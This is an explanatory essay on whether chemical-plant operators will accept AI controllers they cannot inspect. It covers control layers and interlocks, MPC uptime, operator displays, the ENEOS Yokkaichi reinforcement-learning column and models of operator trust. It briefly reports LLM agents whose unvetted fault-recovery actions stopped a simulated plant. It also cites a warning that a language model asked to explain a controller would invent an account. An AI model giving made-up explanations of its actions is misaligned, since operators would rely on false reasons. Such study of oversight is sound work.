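# Whether Plant Operators Will Adopt AI Controllers They Cannot Inspect

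## How AI controllers work in a plant and what inspecting one means

An AI controller is software that sets valves, or the targets that valves work towards, using a rule it learned from data or simulation rather than one an engineer wrote. Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have used automatic control for decades. Their operators supervise the process from the control room and can take over from the automation. They are used to equipment that acts without their approval, but less used to equipment whose actions nobody on site can explain. Whether operators will accept such a controller, and whether they should, depends partly on where it sits in the plant, what equipment surrounds it, and what a person could find out by examining it.

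### One column and its layers of control

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, and the vapour becomes richer in the lighter component as it rises through a stack of trays. Cooling water condenses the vapour at the top. Some of the condensed liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column and improves the separation. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a ten-tray column that separates acetone from isopropanol downstream of a reactor. The plant is hypothetical and its limits are not recommendations for a real one, but its controls are arranged in the usual way.

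The lowest layer consists of PID controllers (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). Each corrects one measured value by moving one valve or setpoint, a setpoint being the target for a measured value. The simulated column has five, in the common variant without the derivative term. Reflux corrects the temperature at the top, steam the temperature at the bottom, and cooling water the pressure. The other two hold the liquid levels at either end of the column by drawing off more or less product. Every one of them computes its valve position by the same formula:

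*u* = *b* + *K*·*e* + *I*

Here *e* is the setpoint minus the measurement, *b* the valve's normal position, *K* a fixed gain and *I* a running total that grows with past errors. Anyone with these values and a calculator can check why the valve moved. With the settings Vyas and Mercangöz chose for pressure, a reading 0.01 bar too high opens the cooling-water valve by 4.5 percentage points at once, and by about 0.4 points more for each minute the error lasts. When they made the cooling water 3 K warmer, the valve went from about 60 to 69 percent open and the pressure never strayed by more than 0.011 bar.

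These loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary control computers and operator screens. Each loop works independently of the others, although more reflux at the top eventually means more liquid to boil at the bottom. Many plants therefore add model predictive control (MPC), the main form of advanced process control, which predicts how the process will behave and adjusts several setpoints together. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes a hierarchy in which an economic optimiser passes targets to the MPC, and the MPC passes setpoints to the PID layer, which carries them out within seconds.

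An AI controller can be added at several points in a plant's control system. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, found that many learned controllers at the lowest layer tune a PID controller, or build its structure into their own, and leave the loop in place. At higher layers, others choose setpoints as prices and demand change. Others work alongside the existing layers, controlling valves that operators previously moved by hand. In the simulated acetone plant, a group of agents built on large language models sits above the PID loops and can change a setpoint or start a standby pump after a fault.

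The simulated plant has 22 alarms, which alert the operator when a value crosses a threshold but take no action themselves. The safety instrumented system is separate equipment that shuts the process down at a dangerous limit, regardless of the controllers' commands. The simulated plant has eleven of these automatic trips, called interlocks. One responds to pressure in the column, which is normally 1.0 bar. At 1.35 bar, it cuts the feed and steam and fully opens the cooling water. This interlock has its own measurement, so a faulty sensor in the DCS does not affect it, and the AI agents cannot change its threshold.

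This arrangement limits the harm that a bad controller can do, but it does not keep the plant running. In 18 of the 20 fault scenarios that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, the plant stopped when nobody intervened. An interlock also cannot open a jammed valve. Operators do much of their work after the PID loops can no longer cope but before an interlock trips, and AI agents of this kind step in during that same interval.

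### How each kind of controller arrives at a move

MPC works out every move afresh. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, and the *Encyclopedia of Systems and Control* describe a cycle that runs roughly like this:

1. The software estimates the present state of the column from the latest measurements.
2. It finds the best steady condition to aim for, given the targets that the operator has entered.
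3. With a model of the column, it searches for the sequence of future moves that approaches this condition at the lowest cost without crossing a limit.
4. It carries out the first move only, then starts again at the next interval with new measurements.

In symbols, step 3 chooses the moves *u*₀, *u*₁, … that minimise the sum of the costs *l*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) over the horizon, plus a term for the state at its end. The predicted states must obey the model, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), and the limits, *h*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≥ 0. An engineer can therefore find out why the MPC cut the reflux by looking up the predicted path, the costs and the limit that ruled out other moves. The reasons can still be hard to follow in the control room. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at the automation company ABB, calls it a known problem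 that operators lose confidence in MPC and deactivate it.

Reinforcement learning does most of its computation in training, before the controller runs the plant. Bloor and colleagues explain it with a small example in which the state is a temperature and a concentration, the controls are settings such as high coolant flow, and a cost function penalises distance from the target and energy use. A policy is a rule that assigns a control to every state. Training starts from a poor policy. The algorithm tries out controls, usually on a simulator, records the resulting states and costs, and repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters towards choices that led to a lower total cost. The same control can have different outcomes. In the example, high coolant flow lowers a medium temperature nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training therefore seeks the lowest average cost over a whole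 run, and the policy may accept a higher cost at one step to reduce later costs by more.

In service the controller does much less than in training. At each interval, the policy takes in measurements and outputs a valve position or a setpoint, usually without forecasting, comparing alternatives or checking a list of limits. If the policy is a neural network, an engineer can print out every parameter and still not find one that means "keep the pressure below 1.1 bar", because training spreads its effect across many parameters. The penalties that shaped the policy's outputs were calculated during training, and the finished policy keeps only their effect.

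Reiter and colleagues note that MPC can guarantee that the process stays within its limits, to the extent that its model is accurate. Standard reinforcement learning has no built-in guarantee that the process will be stable. Researchers increasingly combine the two methods. In one design that Bloor and colleagues describe, a learned controller sets an economic schedule and an MPC below it enforces the limits, so only part of each decision has a written reason.

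### Advisory mode and closed loop

In advisory mode, the system recommends and a person acts. Evonik, a German chemical company, describes one such system, COMPAS, which its Oxeno business uses at Marl and Antwerp. The team simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. For a plant that separates 1-butene from similar molecules, the software shows a recommended operating point on a dashboard, and the operator makes the final decision. Steam use per unit of product fell by about six percent in the first applications.

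In closed loop, the system moves the valves or setpoints itself. In 2021, Kotriwala and colleagues expected that machine learning would usually leave the decision to a person rather than close the loop. That has begun to change. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators at an ENEOS Materials distillation column in Japan typed in the AI controller's settings by hand for six months before it took over directly. Honeywell's Experion Cognition platform both recommends and acts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), though it was a live proof of concept at one petrochemical site when Honeywell announced it in June 2026.

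Industry-wide use of AI controllers is harder to measure. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* cites a Schneider Electric survey of 400 energy and chemicals executives, which put the average company at 3.52 on an autonomy scale that ends at 5. At level 3, automation corrects defined abnormal conditions within programmed limits. At level 4, a system makes some decisions independently, such as switching to a standby pump. Companies can reach much of that score with conventional automation, so the average doesn't show how many AI controllers run in closed loop.

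An operator who does nothing rejects an AI's recommendation but accepts a closed-loop controller's move, perhaps without noticing it. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, urges caution with AI that directly influences control because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

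### Four things that "inspect" can mean

A person can inspect a controller by reading its rule if the rule is interpretable, meaning the rule itself is simple enough to follow from input to output. The PID formula is interpretable, and a learned rule can be too if engineers restrict what the algorithm may learn. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to operation recipes, on the grounds that people still operate or supervise most chemical processes and benefit from a strategy they can interpret.

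When the controller's rule is too complex to read, an operator may instead receive an explanation of why the system gave a particular output. Often a second method produces the explanation afterwards, for instance by ranking the measurements that most influenced the output. The explanation can be wrong about the controller. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Heiko Claussen, chief technologist for AI at the software company AspenTech, warns that a language model asked to explain a controller would be "just making up something". The CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance calls it an open question whether today's explanation tools are adequate for plants. Explanation also differs from what human-factors researchers call transparency, which means displaying the automation's current action, goal and next action, but not necessarily the reasons for them.

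Auditing a controller means using records to check later what it did and why, so it cannot help an operator in the middle of an upset. The same guidance recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell the controller's moves from a person's and reconstruct what happened.

Engineers can also learn a good deal about a controller without inspecting its internals. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* describes how they test a controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa before it goes into service. They run it against historical operating data and then live data, and check its links to the safety and alarm systems. Vyas and Mercangöz tested their agents by injecting faults and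 counting plant stops. With the smallest of their four language models, the plant stopped in 13 of the 20 scenarios when nothing vetted the agent's proposed actions. A second language model acting as judge raised that to 15, while fixed checks on evidence, authority and procedure lowered it to 7. Testing can expose such failures where a plausible account of the reasoning might hide them, but only in the situations that somebody thought to try.

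An operator might read a rule or receive an explanation during a shift, while audits and tests are mostly done by engineers, investigators and regulators, before or after the event. An operator may therefore be unable to inspect a controller that the company's engineers can inspect fairly well, so any claim that people "cannot inspect" a controller needs to specify which people.

### Trust, reliance and adoption

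Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which for an operator means following the controller's advice or leaving it on. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a controller and still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. It seems just as possible that an operator who distrusts a controller will leave it on because the manual work is heavy or a supervisor expects it. More trust is not always better, because calibrated trust matches the system's reliability.

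Adoption means that the controller is installed and stays in routine use. Different people decide whether to install it and whether to keep it running, and Chemical Processing gives an example of each decision from Dow. Dow's specialists tried an AspenTech AI adviser for MPC on a couple of applications but did not release it to operations, because it cost too much for the value it delivered. Operators had no say in that decision. Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, said that if a running system does something an operator cannot explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", since the job is to keep the plant safe and running. This is one engineer's account of a duty, and he does not say how often operators actually turn systems off.

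Evidence about whether companies install a controller is easily confused with evidence about whether operators use it. Sales and installation figures reflect companies' choices, and a controller that operators have switched off still counts as installed. The share of hours a controller stays on is a better measure of reliance. Questionnaires about confidence measure trust, which may not predict either installation or reliance.

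There are four competing views on how inspection matters to the adoption of AI controllers. The first is that operators need explanations and will reject a controller they cannot understand. The second is that a record of good performance and a working manual takeover are enough. The third is that trust should match reliability, so anything shown to operators is useful only if it helps them judge when to rely on the controller and when to step in. The fourth is that engineers and regulators should do the inspecting, because they have the time, records and authority to do it properly.

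## The view that operators reject controllers they cannot understand

When a shift goes wrong, the operator has to account for it, even if a computer moved the valve. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) bases its argument on this responsibility. Operators can turn off any controller whose moves look suspect, and a complex controller will sometimes make such moves. Some are correct but look odd, while others, made after a fault or in conditions the designers never planned for, are completely wrong. An operator who gets no reason for a move cannot tell which kind it is. Leaving the controller on would mean risking the plant on a guess, so the operator switches it off.

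An operator also loses little by switching off the MPC, because the PID loops beneath it keep working. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) traces this arrangement to an industry culture that gives operators wide autonomy, including the freedom to switch off the upper layer if it behaves erratically. The company loses some steam or throughput, but usually too little for anyone to notice in one night, whereas everyone would notice an upset.

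If this account is right, improving the controller won't be enough to make operators accept it. Much of the profit from model predictive control (MPC) comes from doing what operators would not do, such as holding a plant against five or ten limits at once. The better MPC does this, the more often its moves may look wrong to them. This makes MPC, which companies have used since about 1980, a good precedent for AI controllers. Operators who turned off MPC because they didn't know the reason for its moves, even though an engineer could have looked it up, would have more cause to turn off a neural network.

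### A correct move that looks like a mistake

Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues (2015), in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, describe a machine that dries paper. Steam in one dryer section controls the sheet's moisture at the size press, partway along the machine. Steam in the next section controls the moisture at the reel, where the finished paper is wound. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and the second steam pressure reaches its upper limit before the reel moisture recovers. Two separate loops would return the size press moisture to its setpoint and leave the reel moisture off target. The model predictive controller dries the sheet below the setpoint at the size press, because that brings the reel moisture closer to its setpoint.

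Some invented numbers show why this is the better move. Suppose the reel is still 1 point too wet when its steam reaches the limit, and each point of overdrying at the size press takes half a point off the reel. If the MPC minimises the sum of the squared errors, the cost of overdrying by *a* points is:

*a*² + (1 − 0.5*a*)²

The separate loops leave *a* at 0, which gives a cost of 1. The lowest cost, 0.8, occurs at *a* = 0.4, with the size press 0.4 points too dry and the reel 0.8 points too wet. To an operator used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted at the size press. Forbes and colleagues write that some operators see at once what has happened, but many do not.

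That process has two inputs and two outputs. The MPC on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in Canada has 44 inputs and 64 outputs, and Elnawawi and colleagues count more than 400 trends that someone might have to check when it behaves strangely. One possible cause is clamping. Operators often narrow the range within which the MPC may move a variable, perhaps because a sensor is faulty, and then forget to widen it again. Elnawawi (2020), in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control*, describes a case with three inputs and four outputs in which one output, comparable to a feed rate, drops unexpectedly. The cause is a clamped lower limit on an input that has no direct effect on that output. Someone who didn't know the process would have to search all seven variables to find it.

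Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators who have lost confidence in MPC may respond. They may turn it off whenever they don't understand a move, possibly for the rest of the shift, or they may give it all responsibility and blame it for every problem in the process. The second response doesn't fit the view well, because operators who don't understand the controller leave it running without properly supervising it.

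They recommend showing operators where the MPC is taking the process, highlighting the limits that keep a variable off target, and discussing examples like the dryer. Some of the evidence comes from Saudi Aramco, which maintains more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities. The authors who worked there saw clearly better use of MPC where operators had attended basic training and communicated well with engineers. They give no counts, and sites that train their operators well may also maintain their controllers well, which could explain some of the difference.

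Emerson's *Embedded APC tools reduce costs of technology* also states flatly that operators will turn off a controller they don't understand. So many practitioners say this that it is probably at least partly true. But their accounts are not all independent. Ranjan and Kaisare, for instance, take their explanation of why operators switch MPC off from Forbes and colleagues.

### How much installed MPC is in use

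The available figures cover advanced process control in general, most of which is MPC, and they vary widely. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* reports an average uptime of 86 percent from a Shell survey and 77 percent from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* says that companies have activated or optimised under 10 percent of installed systems "in some cases", but does not identify the cases. Lecture slides from the Norwegian oil company Statoil list normal operation with a service factor (the share of time that the controller is on) of at least 99 percent among the steps of an MPC project. This figure reads more like a target than a measurement.

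The two averages are the most informative figures, and they don't fit the view that operators have rejected the technology. But they don't show how the downtime is spread across controllers. An uptime of 86 percent could mean that every controller is off for about one hour in seven, or that about one controller in seven is off for good. Brief interruptions would fit with operators switching a controller off when it makes a move that puzzles them, while permanent ones would suggest that the company had stopped maintaining it.

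Uptime can also overstate reliance, because a controller with clamped limits counts as on even when it can barely move anything. Howard Boder, a consultant with 39 years in industrial digital technology, calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. In *Switching off*, he recalls a refinery where an optimiser on a catalytic cracker had been off for quite a while. The operators had gradually clamped most of the limits on the controllers beneath it, until almost nothing was left to optimise.

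Oil & Gas Journal also reports that a quarter of MPC applications fail within months of commissioning, and that another 40 percent fail within about three years when companies support them poorly and don't monitor them. It cites no study for these numbers. If they are even roughly right, the averages from Shell and Solomon may come from companies that manage their controllers better than most.

### The MPC Elucidator

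Honeywell, which sells MPC, developed operator displays to make its controllers easier to understand. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people have to notice, work out and decide in a job. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not properly help operators monitor the MPC, diagnose its behaviour or adjust it.

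*Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the project, reproduces the old screens. The page for one variable, a bed temperature in a refinery, has about thirty fields. The temperature is 579.3, the MPC predicts it will settle at 581.36, and the upper limit is 600, but an operator has to pick these numbers out from tuning weights and ramp rates. A second page is a grid of 15 controlled variables against 11 inputs, with a number wherever an input affects a variable. To find out why the temperature was heading for 581, an operator would have to combine the grid with limits shown on other pages.

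The new displays gave an overview with alerts, a summary and graphs of how each variable and the optimisation had changed over time. A symbol for each variable compared its current value with the operator's limits and the engineers' hard limits. The symbol changed when the value approached or passed a limit, and when a valve was already fully open or closed. It also showed whether the optimiser was raising the variable, lowering it or returning it to a resting value. A what-if function let operators preview a change. *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (Bullemer, Guerlain and Jamieson, 2005) is a Honeywell patent on a graphical device for individual process variables. On the paper machine, a display like this would have given the operator most of the information they needed by showing that the second steam pressure was stuck at its limit.

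Guerlain and colleagues conclude that good interface design can make advanced automation much less complex to operate and improve people's understanding of it. Elnawawi reports that they consulted end users extensively. Consultation can show whether a display suits the work, but not whether operators who have it leave the MPC on for longer, as the view predicts. The designers also acknowledged that people may find some symbols harder to read than others, and that a single picture may not be able to hold so many relationships.

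People in the industry told Elnawawi and colleagues that the Elucidator did not spread as widely as its makers expected. Many of the problems it addressed were still present in commercial packages in 2021. This counts somewhat against the view, because a company that lost money whenever puzzled operators switched off the MPC should have wanted the Elucidator. But the operators who use the displays don't buy them, and a manager who sees only that the MPC is off may not know that the display is part of the reason.

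### The argument applied to AI

Researchers now make the same argument about learned controllers. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) calls explainability "a prerequisite for adoption" in buildings. It argues that facility managers will disable a system they don't trust, because they are legally responsible for safety and comfort and have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. The paper draws on two projects, one of which uses reinforcement learning to run heating and lighting in a university building. It describes itself as a structured reflection on that experience and claims no formal empirical method. It also says that flickering lights or temperature swings damage trust even after someone has corrected them, and often lead operators to disable the system. In those cases the operators are reacting to bad control, and a good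 explanation might not have helped.

Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, review work on digital twins, virtual copies of a process that can also help to control it. They find that developers concentrate on the technology and often overlook the operators. They cite an industry survey that attributes about half of process deviations to human error. That figure measures mistakes rather than acceptance, and a manager could also use it to argue for giving operators less to do. Their better argument is that operators in a highly automated plant may have to step in only when the automation has already failed, and then need to understand the situation quickly. That is a reason to want operators to understand the automation even if they would never switch it off.

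Writing on the chemical industry relies on similar assertions. Neither the 2025 work on readable operating recipes nor the Dow engineer's remark about the obligation to switch off includes a count of operators who rejected an AI controller because it was opaque.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for going beyond explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation produced by a second model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use the second model instead. If the two agree nine times in ten, the explanation is wrong one time in ten, and the user doesn't know when. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record,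 which predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary score that American courts use. She concludes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs as well.

Her argument is more about whether operators should accept an opaque controller than whether they will. Her example also involves predicting a single outcome from a few facts about a person, while a controller acts repeatedly on a process that its own moves keep changing. Whether a readable rule can control that process as well as an opaque controller has to be determined for each plant. A readable rule also doesn't guarantee that operators will understand what it does. The cost function in the dryer example fits on one line, but the resulting move would still puzzle many of them.

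### Other reasons for switching MPC off

Boder lists eleven main reasons why operators switch advanced control off, and not understanding it is one of them. Several others are faults in the controller: a missing constraint, a wrong model, bad tuning, poor estimates of product quality, or an optimiser that pushes towards the wrong limits. Some operators switch it off because it doesn't make their work easier, or because they prefer to run the unit themselves. Boder doesn't say how common each reason is, so we can't tell from the list how often an explanation would stop operators from switching the controller off.

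MPC models go out of date easily. According to Oil & Gas Journal, ordinary fouling in a heat exchanger can degrade them, and engineers may need days or weeks to diagnose a problem in a large MPC. Kern, in *What has industry learned about model-based multivariable control?*, argues that most models are short-lived because they depend on feedstock, production rate, equipment condition and many other factors. Kern sells a control method that doesn't use such models, so he has an interest in the claim, but it is consistent with a survey cited by Forbes and colleagues, in which a third of MPC users in Japan named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem. An operator may therefore turn off an MPC because its model is bad, even if they understand the controller perfectly well.

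For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and spent over a week formally observing operations. Operators typically turned advanced control off in abnormal situations because it quickly became inappropriate. The paper also describes an incident with an ordinary temperature loop on a catalytic cracker. A blower failed and the unit lost half its combustion air, so the temperature fell. The loop was built to respond to a low temperature by adding hot catalyst, which was the wrong response with so little air. The plant's procedure told operators to enter a falsely low setpoint to stop it. They had to intervene because they could predict what the loop would do.

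Poor upkeep and poor understanding often occur together. McKinsey describes a North American pulp and paper mill where most operators had little faith in the advanced controls and ran the mill by hand. The mill had never properly set up several of the controllers or calibrated some critical sensors. Managers then calibrated the instruments, taught operators what the controllers did, told them to use the controllers and tracked their use on dashboards. Throughput rose by 15 percent, but because the mill made these changes together, nobody can say how much the teaching contributed.

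Clamping connects the two causes more closely. An operator who doesn't trust a move narrows the limits to prevent it. The MPC then has to hold the process with fewer inputs, and may cut the feed or move another variable it would normally leave alone. The new move looks stranger than the first, so the operator has even less reason to trust it. An engineer who arrives months later finds a badly maintained controller, although the trouble may have begun with a correct move that nobody explained. The maintenance record therefore doesn't refute the view, though it does rule out blaming a missing explanation every time an MPC is switched off.

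Boder treats operators' lack of understanding as a training problem. He would teach them how the MPC works, how to switch it on and off, how to change its limits and how to drop a variable. A day in a classroom with a simulator covers much of this, and an operator can learn it without receiving a reason for each move the controller makes. If this general knowledge kept MPC running at the better Saudi Aramco sites, operators might accept an AI controller after enough practice with it, even though no one could explain its individual moves.

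Separating these causes requires an experiment that keeps the controller's quality the same and changes the information operators have. Ranjan and Kaisare, at IIT Madras, built a testbed that could be used for this. It simulates two reactors and a separator that turn a raw material into a product, which breaks down into an unwanted by-product if the temperature gets too high. An MPC sets the target temperatures, and ordinary control loops maintain them. Participants work at screens that resemble a DCS, with an extra page that lists the MPC's actions in a table. Meanwhile, the researchers introduce disturbances and equipment failures. The software logs every keystroke, mouse movement and click, and can run alongside eye trackers and sensors that record brain activity.

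Ranjan and Kaisare built their test platform to measure how operators of differing skill work with model predictive control (MPC) and where their understanding falls short, because few studies had tried to quantify either. Its table of actions resembles the displays that Guerlain and colleagues had found inadequate, so it could serve as the baseline in an experiment. Half the participants would use the table as it is, and the other half would also see which limit led to each move. Everyone would work with the same MPC and face the same faults. Researchers could then use the log to check whether the second group switched the MPC off less often, and whether this held when the MPC was wrong.

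## The view that good performance and manual takeover are enough

Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, have left an AI controller on for more than four years, though it sometimes moves valves in ways no one there would have thought of. The plant is the best evidence for the view that operators don't need reasons for a controller's moves, as long as it performs well on their own equipment and they can stop it when they want to.

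Operators can judge a controller's future moves partly from a long record of good control, whereas even a correct explanation covers only one move. They can also limit the damage from a mistake by taking over, so they can try a controller before it has much of a record. On this view, many of the operators who switched off MPC were reacting to wrong models and poor upkeep, and would have kept a controller that went on working, whether or not they understood it.

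### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, and the column purifies butadiene, one of the raw materials. Waste heat and steam heat the column. Using more waste heat saves steam, but changing the heating also changes how fast the liquid boils, and an unsteady liquid level can spoil the product. Rain or a sudden drop in temperature upsets the balance. According to Control Global, operators restored it by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had tried and failed to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control.

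Yokogawa proposed using reinforcement learning, and the joint project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. Engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the controller on it, and then tested the controller on past and live operating data. Yokogawa (2022) also lists veteran operators' satisfaction with the controller's instructions as a check at this stage. If the energy benefit was unclear, or the controller's behaviour was difficult to explain, the team went back to training the controller.

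For the next six months, the controller only recommended settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said this long review reduced the risk and "helped operators understand and trust the model".

The controller operated the valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, nobody took over manually and the column made no off-spec product. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to ordinary DCS operation. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been running for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

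The steam used to maintain the liquid level fell by about 40 percent compared with manual control (Yokogawa, 2023). This figure does not describe the energy use of the whole plant.

Some operators were nervous during the 35 days, despite the good results. They called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The team says that operators now feel comfortable leaving the controller on, and that people can learn new ways of running the column by watching it. Staff who held an AI workshop for younger colleagues asked them where else they would like to use the controller, and got many more suggestions than expected.

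These calls partly support the view, because the operators got used to moves that had worried them, apparently without being given a reason for each one. But the calls also raise a doubt about manual takeover. The operators could have stopped the AI, but they rang a colleague to ask instead, during a government-subsidised trial of a new technology. They may have let it run unbroken for 840 hours partly out of deference as well as trust. If operators feel they need permission to take over, being able to do so protects them less than it seems to.

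### How far one column can carry the argument

Nearly everything public about the project comes from Yokogawa, which sells the controller, or from its customer. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference where Sakura spoke. Neither company would have had much reason to publicise a column where operators had switched the AI off. Dow's specialists did tell a trade magazine about an AI adviser they had tried and dropped, but one account is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Published accounts therefore probably over-represent successes, by an unknown amount.

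Four years without a failure don't rule out rare failures. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, *t* years without one rule out only rates above about 3/*t* a year, with 95 percent confidence. For four years the limit is 0.75 failures a year, or one every 16 months. A controller that fails once every two years on average has a better than one in eight chance of running for four years without a failure. The record is therefore good evidence that the controller handles ordinary days well, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle the bad day that an operator worries about most.

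A performance record also belongs to a particular version of a controller. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presented this as a sign of robustness. In a later interview, however, plant staff described a new, more stable version that started up after the shutdown, in April 2022. If engineers changed the model, its success afterwards is weaker evidence that a controller can cope with a changed plant. The staff were also working on another version, which they hoped would hold the liquid level within about 2 percent of its target instead of 5. They were relaxed about this because they could return to the current model if the new one did not work. This is the performance view in practice, and it makes sense as long as operators can spot a bad version before it does any harm.

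ENEOS Materials also chose an unusually favourable job for the AI. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked well, and looked for a process that still needed frequent action by operators. The controller took over a tedious task the operators found hard to do well. An operator whose existing controls run smoothly has less to gain from an AI controller and more reason to object to its odd moves.

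The decision to retrain the model when its behaviour was hard to explain counts more directly against the view. By the time the controller reached the operators, engineers had rejected, or been prepared to reject, at least some behaviour they could not make sense of. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its algorithm, although its announcement does not describe the explanations. Yokkaichi therefore shows that operators can accept a controller whose moves surprise them if engineers have examined it first, but not that they would accept one that nobody understood.

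The safety equipment also seems to have helped operators accept the AI. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, the Yokogawa executive Hiroshi Tanoguchi said that many people doubt AI, and that the companies reassured the operators by keeping the existing interlocks and integrating the AI into the DCS. The companies also checked the model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. Asked whether they had been concerned, one member of the plant's staff told interviewers they had "no worries at all", because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could simply stop the AI. Whether such measures reassure staff is a separate question from how well they protect the plant.

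### The pasteurisation plant

The first laboratory evidence for this view came from a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C goes to the output vat, colder milk returns to the start, and hotter milk is burnt and discarded. Participants try to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the raw milk vat run empty. They set the heating themselves but can run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic, so the experimenter can measure how much they rely on the automation.

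In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) used this plant to study what makes people trust a controller and use it. They made the pump respond exactly as requested, with a constant error or with a random error, and varied the display of the pump's rate in the same three ways. Six male engineering students worked with all nine combinations. Their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used the automation when they trusted it, rejected it when they distrusted it, and monitored it less closely the more they trusted it.

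That is close to what the performance view predicts. But Muir and Moray also found that any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the whole system's performance. An operator who sees an AI controller open a valve for no apparent reason may take it as a sign of incompetence. The move might be harmless, or better than anything the operator would have done, and still reduce their trust in the controller. The calls at Yokkaichi fit this pattern. Good performance may therefore not be enough if the operator doesn't recognize it.

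Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function, but not to a separate automatic component or to other systems. If this holds in real plants, an AI controller that behaves oddly on one column should not make operators distrust the rest of their automation.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators' use of a controller depends on their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the controller. Someone who trusts a controller only moderately may still leave it on if they doubt that they could do better by hand. John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) tested this idea in four experiments on a pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. When the automation developed a fault, trust did not collapse at once, and the effects spread over several trials. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence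 and each person's bias accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in how much people used the controllers. Another experiment, with different faults, gave similar results.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into a simple formula for an operator's preference for automatic control:

*P* = *T* − *C*

Here *T* is trust in the automation and *C* is the operator's confidence in their own manual control. Trust changes gradually as the operator sees how the automation performs. Leaving out random variation, its value in period *n* is:

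*T*ₙ = (1 − *s*)·*T*ₙ₋₁ + *s*·*B*ₙ

*B* is the operator's belief about how capable the automation is, and *s* determines how quickly trust responds to that belief. Self-confidence follows the same rule, with a belief about manual control in place of *B*. An operator using the automation switches to manual when *P* falls below −*θ*, and switches back only when *P* rises above *θ*. For the pasteurisation plant, Gao and Lee set *s* to 0.5 and *θ* to about 0.27.

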